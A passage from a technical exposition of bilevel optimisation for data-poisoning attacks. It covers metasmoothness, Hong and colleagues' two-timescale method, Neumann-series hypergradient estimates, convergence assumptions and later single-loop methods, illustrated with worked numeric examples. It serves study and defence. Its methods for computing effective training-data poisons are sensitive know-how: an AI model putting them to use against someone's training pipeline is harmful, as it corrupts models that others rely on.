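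A finite gradient can also be useless. In the earlier example with g(x, y) = xy, where the attacker's objective jumps at x = 0, the gradient is zero everywhere else and doesn't show where the jump is. Engstrom and colleagues blame a milder form of the same problem, a lack of smoothness in the map from data to trained model. In optimisation theory, a function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. A gradient step of size 1/β then lowers the function by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2β. If β is very large, this safe step is too small to be useful.

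They call this property of a training routine its metasmoothness. To measure it, they train one model on the original data, a second on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and a third on data shifted twice as far in that direction. For each parameter, they check whether it moves the same way from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. The score is the average agreement, with more weight on parameters that move further. It is 1 if every parameter keeps its direction and −1 if every parameter reverses. The test needs no gradients, so errors in REPLAY can't distort it. The running example would score 1, because its trained parameter is a linear function of the data.

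They applied the test to a small deep network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, shifting the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard training routines scored badly. Scores improved when the layers were wider, when the network's final output was scaled down, and when batch normalisation, which standardises values inside the network, came before each nonlinear function instead of after it. The best-scoring routines lost only a little accuracy. More importantly, routines with higher scores had more useful gradients, which let an attacker raise the validation loss further by changing the training images. The score is a rough guide because it is measured along one random direction from one starting point, but this correlation is the relevant check on it.

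An attacker can't choose how the victim trains, so making the training routine metasmooth is of limited use to them. They can compute the poison on a metasmooth stand-in and hope it also works on the victim's ordinary routine. In the one case Engstrom and colleagues report, it did, though the attack was somewhat weaker.

Smoother training makes the exact gradient useful but doesn't reduce the computation it requires. Each gradient still takes several training runs and is used for only one small change to the data. Every double-loop method has this limitation, however efficiently it computes the gradient, because it solves the training problem almost completely before each outer step.

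## The two-timescale method of Hong, Wai, Wang and Yang

A double-loop method needs a rule for how long to train the model before each change to the data. Ghadimi and Wang (2018) gave such a rule in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming* and proved how many steps the whole procedure takes. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for bilevel problems.

At outer step k, the attacker holds the data at xₖ and takes tₖ gradient steps on the training loss g. They then evaluate the hypergradient formula at the resulting parameters and take one step on x. With exact gradients and a well-chosen step size, each inner step multiplies the distance to y*(xₖ) by at most (Q − 1)/(Q + 1), where Q is the condition number of the training problem. In the running example Q is 1, so one step of size ½ reaches the minimiser. In the two-parameter model with curvatures 2 and 0.02, Q is 100, and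 it takes about 115 steps to reduce the distance tenfold.

Training normally uses random samples of the data, so its gradients are noisy. Ghadimi and Wang's bound on the distance then falls only in proportion to 1/√tₖ, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. For a non-convex l, the usual case in poisoning, they set tₖ to √(k + 1), rounded up. By the 10,000th outer step, a training run is 100 steps long, and the attacker has taken about 670,000 inner steps.

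Hong, Wai and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, raise two practical objections to this design. First, the gradients of the two problems may arrive together, as in a sequential game where both players keep moving, so x cannot be held fixed while the inner loop finishes. Second, the number of inner steps, tₖ, is hard to choose. An attacker who trains a stand-in model on their own computer can hold x fixed for as long as they like, so only the second objection applies to ordinary poisoning. The first matters when the victim keeps learning during the attack, as a reinforcement learner may.

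### One step each

Hong and colleagues drop the inner loop. Each iteration takes one step on the parameters and one on the data:

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − βₖ h_g, and then xₖ₊₁ = P_X(xₖ − αₖ h_f).

Here h_g is a noisy estimate of the training gradient ∇_y g(xₖ, yₖ), such as the gradient on a random batch of data. The estimate h_f approximates the surrogate gradient a − CH⁻¹b, with all four terms evaluated at xₖ and the new parameters yₖ₊₁. The step sizes βₖ and αₖ are positive, and their ratio αₖ/βₖ tends to zero, so the data change more and more slowly relative to the parameters.

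This method is a case of two-timescale stochastic approximation (TTSA), a family of methods that solve two coupled equations from noisy measurements by updating one unknown faster than the other. Vivek Borkar analysed such methods in 1997. Here, one equation sets the training gradient to zero and the other sets the attacker's gradient to zero. If the budget binds, the second condition is instead that no small allowed change to the data lowers l.

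The operator P_X enforces the budget by replacing any point outside X, the set of allowed changes, with the nearest point inside. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, P_X cuts every larger change back to the limit. If it limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, P_X shrinks a change that is too large by scaling all its entries by the same factor. Both operations take almost no computation.

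Hong and colleagues require X to be convex, which means that any point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed. A cap on the number of altered items makes X non-convex. For example, suppose the attacker may change only one of two values. The attacker may raise either one by 1, but the midpoint between those two options raises both by ½, which isn't allowed. An attacker with such a cap has to choose the items first and then use the method to decide how to change them. Label flips don't fit either, because there are no allowed values between one label and another.

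### Two iterations by hand

In the running example, the training gradient is 2y − 1 − x and the surrogate gradient is ¼(x − 1) + ½(y − 3). The method starts from honest data and a trained model, x = y = 1, with β = 0.4 and α = 0.2. We assume that there is no noise and that the attacker can invert H exactly.

The training gradient is zero at the start, so y stays at 1. The surrogate gradient is −1, and x moves to 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. In the second iteration the training gradient is 2 − 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which moves y to 1.08. The surrogate gradient is now 0.05 − 0.96 = −0.91, which moves x to 1.382. The table continues the run and compares each y with the exact minimiser for the data it was trained on.

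| Iteration | y | Exact minimiser | Surrogate gradient | Exact gradient | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.1 | −0.91 | −0.90 | 1.382 |
| 3 | 1.169 | 1.191 | −0.820 | −0.809 | 1.546 |
| 10 | 1.606 | 1.617 | −0.388 | −0.383 | 2.312 |

The iteration stops only when both gradients are zero. Setting the training gradient to zero gives 2y = 1 + x. The surrogate gradient then becomes ½(x − 3), which is zero only at x = 3. The only fixed point is therefore x = 3 and y = 2, the best attack found earlier. With the exact gradient and the same α, x would be 2.303 after ten steps instead of 2.312, so the attacker loses nothing here by not training to the end.

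With the budget [0, 2], the run is the same until the seventh iteration, when x would move past 2 and the projection returns it to 2. The parameters then approach 1.5, where the surrogate gradient is −0.5. Each outer step there would move x to 2.1, but the projection returns it to 2, which is the constrained optimum.

### Why the parameters keep up

The error in the surrogate gradient comes from the gap between y and the exact minimiser. Ghadimi and Wang prove that this error is at most a constant L times the gap. In the running example L is ½, which matches the second row of the table, where a gap of 0.02 gives an error of 0.01. In general L contains a term proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the smallest curvature of the training loss, so a small gap can cause a large error if the loss is nearly flat in some directions.

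Each inner step shrinks the gap, and each outer step widens it again by moving the minimiser. In the running example, an inner step multiplies the gap by 1 − 2β, which is 0.2, and moving x by d shifts the minimiser by d/2. If x keeps moving by d per iteration, the gap after each inner step settles at d/8. With β = 0.02 it would settle at 12d. For small β the gap is roughly proportional to d/β, and therefore to α/β, since d is α times the gradient.

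An attacker who gets the ratio wrong overshoots. With β = 0.02 and α = 1, the parameters hardly respond at first, and the attacker keeps raising x to compensate. After nine iterations x has reached 4.25, while y is only 1.36. If y never moved from 1, x would approach 5. In this example x eventually returns to 3, but the intermediate values are poor attacks. At x = 4.25 a fully trained learner would give the attacker an objective of 1.39, compared with 1 at the optimum.

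Without noise, a constant ratio such as the ½ in the table is enough. Noise in the training gradient keeps the parameters jittering around the minimiser with a variance proportional to β, so β has to shrink to zero for the jitter to vanish. But a smaller β also makes the parameters follow x more slowly, so the attacker must shrink α faster than β, with the ratio α/β tending to zero.

For a non-convex l, Hong and colleagues decrease β as k^(−2/5) and α as k^(−3/5). The squared lag, proportional to (α/β)², then shrinks at the same rate as the jitter. The ratio α/β falls slowly, taking 100,000 iterations to reach a tenth of its initial value.

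Continuing from the previous parameters matters as much as the step sizes. As written, Ghadimi and Wang's inner loop starts from the same y₀ at every outer step. Hong and colleagues point out that with tₖ = 1, that method's error bound has a constant term that never vanishes. The running example has the same defect. One step of size 0.4 from y₀ = 1 always gives y = 0.6 + 0.4x, and x settles at 3.22. With a step of 0.1, it settles at 4.33. A learner that continues from its last position accumulates progress over the iterations, so the fixed point is x = 3 even with β = 0.1.

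The method requires tuning two step sizes instead of tₖ. Hong and colleagues tested it on data hypercleaning, the benign reweighting task that Liao and colleagues later used with BERT. They trained a logistic regression on 50,000 images of clothing, each with a 40% chance of a corrupted label. They tried four values between 0.001 and 10 for the constant in each step size.

Averaged over three runs, TTSA did better for the same number of samples than Ghadimi and Wang's method and two others, one using full gradients and the other large-batch gradients. This supports the claim that a single loop can save computation on a real data set. But the inner problem was strongly convex, as the theory requires, so the test provides little evidence about neural networks.

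### Estimating the gradient from samples

The hand calculation used the exact inverse of H. For a real model, the attacker cannot compute even H exactly, because the training loss is an average over many examples and the attacker sees only samples of it. Averaging the inverses of sampled Hessians would give the wrong answer. If the curvature is 1 in half the samples and 3 in the other half, the mean is 2 and its inverse is ½, but the average of the inverses is ⅔.

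Hong and colleagues adapt a routine of Ghadimi and Wang that uses only products of sampled matrices. Let L_g be an upper bound on the curvature of the training loss, and let c_h be a number between 0 and 1. At each iteration the attacker

1. picks a whole number p at random from 0, 1, …, t_max − 1, all equally likely;
2. draws one sample of the attacker's objective, which gives estimates of a and b, one sample of the training loss for C, and p further samples for the Hessians H₁, …, Hₚ;
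3. multiplies b by the p factors I − (c_h/L_g)Hᵢ, one after another, and scales the result by t_max c_h/L_g;
4. multiplies this vector by C and subtracts it from a, which gives h_f.

Each factor needs only one Hessian-vector product.

To find the mean of the estimate, write η for c_h/L_g and first hold p fixed. The samples are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, and the scaled product has mean t_max η(I − ηH)ᵖ. Now average over p. Each value has probability 1/t_max, which cancels the scaling and leaves

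η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^(t_max − 1)].

This is the Neumann series for H⁻¹, cut off after t_max terms. The random p picks one term of the series, and the factor t_max makes up for the terms the attacker did not compute.

The running example has no noise, so Hong and colleagues' formula gives c_h = ½. Since L_g = 2, η is 0.25 and each factor is ½. With t_max = 3, the estimate of the inverse is 0.75, 0.375 or 0.1875, depending on p. The mean is 0.4375, and the true inverse is 0.5. At x = y = 1, where b = −2 and C = −1, the three possible gradients are −1.5, −0.75 and −0.375. Their mean is −0.875, the same as the three-term series gave earlier.

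The constant c_h protects against noisy Hessians. Ghadimi and Wang in effect set it to 1, which is safe if no sampled Hessian has curvature above L_g. Suppose instead that the average curvature is 2, with L_g = 2, but each sample gives either 0 or 4. With c_h = 1 the factors are 1 and −1, so their product always has magnitude 1. The estimate still has the right mean, ½, but its magnitude is always t_max/2. Hong and colleagues set c_h to μ/(μ² + σ²), where σ² measures the noise in the second derivatives. Here c_h is ¼ and the factors become 1 and ½, so products shrink on average as they get longer. The series converges more slowly, however, and needs more terms for the same accuracy.

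Picking p at random adds noise even when every sample is exact. In the running example at x = y = 1, the variance of h_f is 0.22 with t_max = 3 but about 9 with t_max = 30, because the estimate is usually close to zero and occasionally very large. The variance grows in proportion to t_max. Hong and colleagues state a variance bound that doesn't depend on t_max, but their derivation drops a factor of t_max that remains after squaring the scaling factor and averaging over p. This error matters little for the theory, since t_max grows slowly.

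An attacker can also avoid the problem by summing all the terms from one set of t_max − 1 sampled Hessians. The sum has the same mean and its variance is never larger, but it takes about twice the average number of Hessian-vector products.

### What "single-loop" leaves out

Cutting off the series biases the gradient, and the bias must vanish for the attack to converge to the right point. Hong and colleagues require it to shrink at least as fast as the square root of the outer step size. The bias falls exponentially with t_max, so t_max only needs to grow like log k. The method is single-loop only in the sense that it takes one training step per outer step. Each iteration still loops over a random number of sampled Hessians, and the average number grows slowly.

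The length of this loop depends on the flattest direction. Suppose α falls like k to the power −3/5, and the attacker wants the missing fraction of the series to be at most the square root of that rate, k to the power −3/10. In the running example, the attacker needs three terms after 1,000 iterations and six after a million. In the two-parameter model, with η = 0.25 and a smallest curvature of 0.02, the attacker needs more than 400 terms after 1,000 iterations and about 830 after a million. So nearly all the computation on a badly conditioned problem goes into the Hessian-vector products.

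In the introduction to their recent KFAC paper, Liao and colleagues leave out this loop and list "Hong et al., 2023" among the methods that replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. Their bibliography shows that they mean this paper, published in the *SIAM Journal on Optimization* in 2023. The description is wrong for the estimator above, which uses sampled Hessians and whose mean approaches the true inverse as t_max grows. The estimator reduces to a multiple of the identity only when t_max = 1, because p is then always 0. Liao and colleagues name only DARTS and SAMA when they discuss the identity approximation in more detail.

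The framework allows other surrogate gradients, including some that don't use a Hessian. Hong and colleagues apply it to actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring under the current policy (the rule for choosing actions), and the actor adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The critic solves the inner problem and takes the larger steps.

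In this case the policy gradient theorem expresses the outer gradient directly through the critic's estimates, so the attacker's formula with H⁻¹ is unnecessary. This surrogate equals the true gradient if the critic can represent the true values exactly and has converged. DARTS and SAMA also leave out the Hessian, but they do so to save computation, and this introduces an error.

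## What is proved about the method, and under which assumptions

Hong and colleagues prove that their single-loop method approaches a point where no small change to the data helps the attacker, and they bound the number of iterations this takes. The proof requires the training loss to have a single, well-behaved minimum. This holds for regularised logistic regression but generally not for deep networks.

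### Conditions on the learner, the attacker and the noise

Most of the conditions concern the training loss g. For every allowed x, g must be strongly convex in y, with curvature of at least μ > 0 in every direction. Its gradient in y must be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant L_g times the distance moved in y. The second derivatives H and C must also be Lipschitz, in both x and y, and the norm of C can't exceed some constant B_C.

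The attacker's objective f must have Lipschitz gradients, and its gradient in the parameters y must be bounded, with ‖∇_y f(x, y)‖ ≤ B_f for all x and y. The proof also uses a condition missing from the published list of assumptions, that ∇_x f is Lipschitz in x as well as in y. *A Single-Timescale Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its version of the list.

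The estimate h_g must be unbiased and have a variance of at most σ_g²(1 + ‖∇_y g‖²), so its noise may grow with the gradient. The estimate h_f may be biased, but its bias must shrink with the outer step size, and its variance must stay below a constant σ_f². The set X of allowed changes must be closed and convex.

The running example meets all of these conditions except the bound on the attacker's slope. That slope is y − 3, which is unbounded if y can be any number. But in the run computed above, y stays between 1 and 2, so the slope never exceeds 2 in size and we can use B_f = 2.

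### How large the bias can be

The estimator h_f uses t_max terms of the Neumann series for H⁻¹. Hong and colleagues bound the resulting bias by

(B_C B_f / μ) (1 − c_h μ/L_g)^(t_max),

where c_h is the constant that protects against noisy Hessians. The bound comes from the missing terms. In a direction with curvature h, they add up to (1 − ηh)^(t_max)/h, with η = c_h/L_g. This is largest in the flattest direction, where h = μ. Multiplying by the largest possible sizes of C and b gives the bound.

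In the running example, B_C = 1, B_f = 2, μ = L_g = 2 and c_h = ½, so the bound is 0.5 to the power t_max, which is 0.125 with three terms. At x = y = 1, the mean estimate was −0.875 and the true gradient is −1, so they differ by exactly the bound.

The bound also requires c_h to be at most 1. If the samples were exact, the formula c_h = μ/(μ² + σ²) would give 50 in the two-parameter model, where μ is 0.02. Because σ² is only an upper limit on the noise, the attacker can choose a larger σ² to bring c_h down to 1. Each extra term then reduces the bound by 1%. If B_C B_f = 1, the bound starts at 50 and takes about 600 terms to reach 0.125.

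### Two inequalities that depend on each other

The proof follows two quantities. One is the tracking error D, the expected squared distance between the parameters and the exact minimiser for the data they were last trained on. The other is M, the expected squared distance that x moves in one iteration. With constant step sizes α and β, one training step gives

Dₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − μβ/2) Dₖ + (2/(μβ)) L_y² Mₖ + β²σ_g².

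The first term on the right is the old error, which the training step reduces because g is strongly convex. The second term arises because the attacker has moved the data, which moves the minimiser. The constant L_y = B_C/μ bounds how far the minimiser moves per unit of movement in x, and this constant equals ½ in the running example. The last term comes from the noise in the training gradient.

One step on the data gives

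E l(xₖ₊₁) ≤ E l(xₖ) − (1/(2α) − L_f/2) Mₖ₊₁ + α(2L²Dₖ₊₁ + 2b₀² + σ_f²),

where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of ∇l, b₀ is the largest bias, and L converts a gap in the parameters into an error in the surrogate gradient. If α is small enough, moving the data lowers the attacker's objective, apart from the errors in the last bracket.

Neither inequality is enough alone, since D depends on M and the progress in l depends on D. Hong and colleagues add each inequality up over the whole run and substitute one into the other. A move of expected squared size M lowers the objective by an amount proportional to M/α. It also increases later tracking errors, which can raise the objective by an amount proportional to αM/β². The gain is larger as long as α/β is small enough, and they require

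α/β ≤ μ/(8 L L_y).

In the running example the right-hand side is 1. The run in the table used a ratio of ½, which satisfies the condition. The run that overshot to x = 4.25 used a ratio of 50.

A small constant ratio α/β is enough to combine the inequalities, but three errors remain. The first comes from the starting distance from the solution and is proportional to 1/(αK) after K iterations. The second is the jitter, proportional to β, and the third is the squared lag, proportional to (α/β)².

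These errors determine the step sizes for a non-convex l. If α = K^(−p) and β = K^(−q), the errors shrink with exponents 1 − p, q and 2(p − q). Since 2(1 − p) + 2q + 2(p − q) = 2, the smallest exponent can't exceed 2/5. It reaches 2/5 when p = 3/5 and q = 2/5, which are the values Hong and colleagues use. No other choice of step sizes improves this bound, so a faster rate would need a better estimator or a tighter analysis.

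### The rates

The guarantee depends on the shape of l, the attacker's objective evaluated on the model that results from training under the attack. Hong and colleagues know of no general test for whether l is convex, so an attacker has to check case by case. In the table, ε is the target accuracy for the measured quantity, and the sample counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last two columns are for Ghadimi and Wang's double-loop method.

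| Shape of l | Steps α and β | What the bound measures | Rate | Single loop, samples at each level | Double loop, inner samples | Double loop, outer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | k^(−1), k^(−2/3) | Squared distance to the best attack | K^(−2/3) | ε^(−3/2) | ε^(−2) | ε^(−1) |
| Convex | K^(−3/4), K^(−1/2) | Gap in l from the best attack | K^(−1/4) | ε^(−4) | ε^(−4) | ε^(−2) |
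| Weakly convex | K^(−3/5), K^(−2/5) | Squared gradient, or its equivalent under a budget | K^(−2/5) | ε^(−5/2) | ε^(−3) | ε^(−2) |

The rates in these rows are for different quantities, so the slower rate in the second row doesn't mean that convex attacks are harder than non-convex ones. The result in that row also requires X to be bounded.

The running example falls in the first row, where the guarantee covers the last iterate. Reducing the squared distance to x = 3 by a factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times as many iterations. Hong and colleagues also suggest constants for the step sizes, but these are extremely cautious. They give a first outer step of less than 0.002 for the running example, about a hundredth of the 0.2 that worked above. On a problem with the condition number of the two-parameter model, the outer step would take at least 35 million iterations to halve.

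Poisoning problems usually fall in the last row. A function is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes it convex, so every function with a Lipschitz gradient is weakly convex. For example, the cubic attack l(x) = x³ − x on [−2, 2] becomes convex when we add 6x².

For this row the guarantee must account for the budget, because the gradient need not be zero at the best allowed attack. With x limited to [0, 2], the running example's best attack is x = 2, where the gradient of l is −½. Hong and colleagues therefore use a different test of whether the attacker can still improve from a point z. They find the allowed x that minimises l(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − z‖², with ρ large enough to make the minimum unique, and measure its distance from z. At z = 2 this distance is zero. At z = 1 with ρ = 1, the minimiser is about 1.67, so the distance is about 0.67 and the attacker can still improve.

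When there is no budget, the result implies that the expected squared gradient shrinks as K^(−2/5). Reducing the squared gradient to ε takes about ε^(−5/2) iterations, so making the gradient itself ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many. The theorem uses constant step sizes that depend on the planned length of the run, whereas Hong and colleagues' experiment uses decreasing ones. The result applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run, so the last iterate may be worse.

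### What the comparison with the double loop hides

For a non-convex l, the single-loop method needs fewer inner samples than Ghadimi and Wang's method, but more outer samples. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, Ghadimi and Wang's method needs 1,000,000 inner samples and 10,000 outer samples, while the single-loop method needs 100,000 of each.

The sample counts alone don't determine which method requires less computation, because both methods need Hessian-vector products at every outer step. As a rough estimate, if one product per outer step is enough, the double loop computes about a million gradients and products in total, and the single loop a few hundred thousand. If the problem is badly conditioned and each outer step needs 200 products, the double loop computes about three million and the single loop about 20 million. For a convex l, the single loop has no advantage even in sample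 counts.

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about ε^(−2) samples on a single-level non-convex problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues attribute the bilevel method's higher sample requirement to the separation of the step sizes, which prevents the attacker from using the usual step of order 1/√k. They argue that the separation is needed because the surrogate gradient is computed at inaccurate parameters. Later methods that correct for this inaccuracy need about ε^(−2) samples or fewer.

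Hong and colleagues found that the double loop's bound contains a constant term when only one inner step is taken. This term arises because the inner loop always starts from the same point, y₀. Ghadimi and Wang bound the inner error by the distance from y₀ to the current minimiser, multiplied by a factor that shrinks only with more inner steps. The single-loop inequality replaces that distance with Dₖ, the error left by the previous iteration, so reductions accumulate from one iteration to the next.

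### Which attacks meet the conditions

Hong and colleagues' example, data hypercleaning with logistic regression, meets the conditions. The training loss includes a penalty λ‖y‖², which makes the curvature at least 2λ in every direction. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds the norm of the input, so C and ∇_y f are bounded. Both remain bounded if the attacker maximises the validation loss instead of minimising it, because changing the sign of f doesn't change the size of its gradient.

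The conditions are slightly harder to verify when the attacker alters the inputs themselves, because C then contains a term that grows with the parameters y, and no single constant bounds it for all y. In practice, the penalty keeps the parameters within a fixed region. If no sampled gradient of the unpenalised loss is larger than G and the inner steps are small, ‖y‖ can't exceed the larger of its starting value and G/(2λ). The conditions hold within that region, and the proof doesn't use them outside it.

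The constants can still be very large. With λ = 0.001, μ is 0.002 if the data add no curvature in some direction, and L contains a term proportional to 1/μ², which is 250,000. The support vector machine in Biggio and colleagues' attack doesn't meet the conditions, because the hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink.

Assuming that ∇_y f is bounded excludes some attackers who try to do as much damage as possible. If f is minus a squared error, its gradient grows with the error the attack causes. If X is bounded and the training problem is strongly convex, the trained parameters stay in a bounded region, which limits this growth. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer contains the other layers' weights as factors, so it can be unbounded even when the loss has a bounded slope in the network's output.

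Deep networks also violate strong convexity, because their training loss has many minimisers. Adding a penalty on large weights usually doesn't make the minimiser unique, because swapping two neurons changes neither the loss nor the penalty. Grazzi and colleagues list a unique minimiser among the restrictive assumptions of current methods.

A poor attack can satisfy the non-convex guarantee even when every condition holds. The cubic example meets all the conditions on [−2, 2], with a training loss of curvature 2 and an attacker's slope of 1, but an attacker who stops at the example's local minimum has already achieved what the theorem guarantees. A defender therefore can't treat the damage from such a run as the worst case.

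### When training has flat directions

If the training loss is convex but not strongly convex, the attacker's objective may jump, as in the earlier example with g(x, y) = xy. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023) show when this can happen in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*. They use the optimistic definition of the objective, in which the learner picks the minimiser that is best for the attacker. If the set of minimisers is non-empty, closed and bounded for every x, this objective is continuous for every continuous f if and only if the set changes continuously with x. So if a tiny change in the data can make the set of trained models jump, the attacker's objective is discontinuous for some continuous f.

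A unique minimiser doesn't remove the difficulty. Chen, Xu and Zhang construct a training loss with q parameters arranged in a chain:

g(y) = ⅛(y₁ − 1/√q)² + ⅛ Σ (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ)².

At the minimum, every parameter equals 1/√q. A learner that starts from zero can move only y₁ in its first gradient step, because every other parameter equals its neighbours. The second step can move y₂, the third y₃, and so on. The attacker's objective depends only on x and the second half of the chain, and its gradient in x is zero as long as that half stays at zero.

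For any fixed number of steps, Chen, Xu and Zhang choose a chain of coordinates so long that its second half hasn't moved by the last step. The attacker stays at x = 0 throughout, although the true objective is ½(x + 1)², whose gradient there is 1. The result covers all methods that only change a coordinate after some gradient has been nonzero in it, including Ghadimi and Wang's. The single-loop method also stays at x = 0 here, because g doesn't depend on x, so the term with H⁻¹ drops out.

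This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' theorem. Any particular chain is strongly convex, but its smallest curvature, μ, is about 0.6/q². For a chain of q = 2,000 parameters, μ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the theorem's constants enormous. The construction shows that an attacker needs a useful lower bound on the curvature as well as a unique minimiser. However, it is a worst case and isn't evidence that ordinary learners have this structure.

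Chen, Xu and Zhang's positive result replaces strong convexity with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

‖∇_y g‖² ≥ 2μ (g − min g),

which makes the training gradient large whenever the loss is far above its minimum. It allows several minimisers and some non-convexity, and researchers have used it to analyse the training of neural networks. The earlier learner whose estimate is y₁ + y₂ satisfies it with μ = 4. Under this and some smoothness conditions, the set of minimisers moves continuously, gradient descent reaches it quickly, and a method that uses only gradients finds a stationary point of the optimistic objective.

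But an attacker may not want such a point. In that example, the optimistic solution for an attacker who wanted y₁ to be 3 was to leave the data unchanged. A learner that starts from zero then returns y₁ = ½, which gives the attacker an objective of 3.125. The best attack on that learner gives 2.5.

### When the victim starts afresh

Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, argue that neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic reading describes what common algorithms find. They distinguish a cold start, which retrains from the same initial parameters after every change to x, from a warm start, which continues from the last parameters. The single-loop method uses a warm start, with one training step per change to x. The victim of a poisoning attack normally uses a cold start, training a new model on the final data.

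Under strong convexity, both lead to the same unique minimiser when training runs to convergence, so the difference between them doesn't matter in Hong and colleagues' theory. When there are several minimisers, the two can lead to different models.

For example, suppose a learner has two parameters and one training point, and the attacker alternates between a point that the model fits whenever y₁ = 1 and one that it fits whenever y₁ + y₂ = 3. Gradient descent on squared error moves to the nearest solution each time. With warm starts, the parameters move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and so on, approaching (1, 2), which fits both points. If the attacker wanted (1, 2), the attack appears to have succeeded. But the victim trains on only the final point. If that is the point fitted by y₁ + y₂ = 3, a new learner starting from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5).

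Vicol and colleagues found the same effect in dataset distillation, a benign task that looks for a few artificial examples that train a model as well as the full data does. In one experiment they trained a small neural network on two artificial points while moving the points, and the network learned to separate two classes arranged in concentric rings. The network had learned from the whole path of the points, so new networks trained on only the final pair, or on any single earlier pair, did badly.

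They then distilled larger image data sets into one or ten artificial examples. The table gives accuracy on the original data, where guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | MNIST, 1 example | MNIST, 10 examples | CIFAR-10, 1 example | CIFAR-10, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% | 17.6% | 46.9% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% | 50.3% | 59.8% |
| Warm start, then a new model | 12.9% | 17.1% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

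The warm start appears far better until a new model is trained on its output, and that model performs close to guessing. An attacker therefore can't tell from the parameters at the end of a single-loop run whether the poison works, and has to train a new model to find out. Distillation is an extreme case, though, because the artificial examples are the whole training set. In most poisoning attacks, most of the data is clean and fixed, so the model has fewer ways to retain traces of earlier poison, but a network with more parameters than training examples still has some.

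The approximate inverse also affects which attack the method finds. When there are several minimisers, H has directions with no curvature, so it has no inverse. Vicol and colleagues show that a Neumann series with K terms and step η acts roughly like the inverse of H + I/(ηK), which always exists. Using this inverse gives the response of a learner whose objective penalises moving away from its current parameters.

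With η = 0.25 and K = 40, the penalty adds 0.1 to every curvature, so a direction with curvature 0.02 appears to respond with strength about 8 instead of 50. The attacker therefore tends to prefer changes to the data that act through steeper directions, even if a flatter one would move the model further.

Vicol and colleagues also prove that, among equally good solutions, a cold start with exact gradients finds the one closest to the starting x. For a poisoner, this solution would change the data least, but the proof assumes quadratic objectives and training to convergence from zero. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) points out that Vicol and colleagues don't consider training that restarts each time and stops after a fixed number of steps, which is how most victims train.

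## Later single-loop methods: faster rates and no second derivatives

For a non-convex l, the two-timescale method needs about ε^(−5/2) samples, compared with about ε^(−2) for stochastic gradient descent on a single-level problem. Later methods matched the single-level rate, replaced the loop of Hessian-vector products with one running vector, and then removed the need for second derivatives. All sample counts below are for reaching a squared gradient norm of ε and omit constants and logarithmic factors. Some papers bound the gradient's norm instead of its square, so their published exponents are twice those given here.

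### One timescale instead of two

The two-timescale method slows down the changes to the data so that the parameters can keep up. STABLE, the method of Chen, Sun and colleagues, instead moves the parameters along with the minimiser. If the data change by s, the minimiser moves by about −H⁻¹Cᵀs, and STABLE adds this vector to the usual training step. In the running example the vector is s/2, so when x moves from 1 to 1.2, the correction moves y from 1 to the new minimiser, 1.1. The correction is exact here because the minimiser is a linear function of x. In general it leaves an error proportional to the square of the change.

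Because most of the lag is gone, both step sizes can shrink as 1/√k, and STABLE needs ε^(−2) samples. But it keeps a running estimate of H and inverts it at every iteration, so Chen, Sun and colleagues recommend it when samples are hard to obtain or the model is small.

*Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems* (Chen, Sun and Yin, 2021) shows that the correction is unnecessary. Its method, ALSET, takes plain alternating steps like the two-timescale method but keeps the ratio of the step sizes constant. ALSET also needs ε^(−2) samples, and its improvement over the two-timescale method comes almost entirely from the proof.

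The earlier proof allowed for the worst case, in which the minimiser always moves away from the parameters. But much of the movement in x is noise, which is as likely to move the minimiser closer to the parameters as further away. Suppose y is 0.1 above the minimiser in the running example and noise moves x up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. The minimiser moves by 0.05 either way, so the gap becomes 0.05 or 0.15, and its mean square rises from 0.01 to 0.0125. If a training step removes only 1% of the squared gap, the earlier inequality adds 0.25 for the same noise, a hundred times the true increase of 0.0025.

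This cancellation works if the minimiser responds almost linearly to small changes in x, which requires its derivative to be Lipschitz. Chen, Sun and Yin prove that the usual smoothness conditions guarantee this. The rest of the movement in x is systematic, and it decreases l by more than enough to offset the lag it causes.

Chen, Sun and Yin get their best bound in terms of the condition number κ by taking on the order of κ⁴ training steps per outer step. For the two-parameter model, where κ is 100, that is about 100 million training steps. Taking one training step per outer step still gives the ε^(−2) rate, but with larger constants.

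### Momentum from earlier samples

Khanduri, Zeng and colleagues reduced the number of samples to ε^(−3/2) in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization via Double-Momentum* (2021). Four of them had earlier developed the two-timescale method. For ε = 0.01, the three rates give 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 samples.

Their method, SUSTAIN, reuses gradients from earlier iterations to reduce noise. A plain average would be out of date, because the earlier gradients belong to earlier data and parameters. Momentum estimators of this kind correct for the change:

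hₖ = G(wₖ, s) + (1 − θ)[hₖ₋₁ − G(wₖ₋₁, s)].

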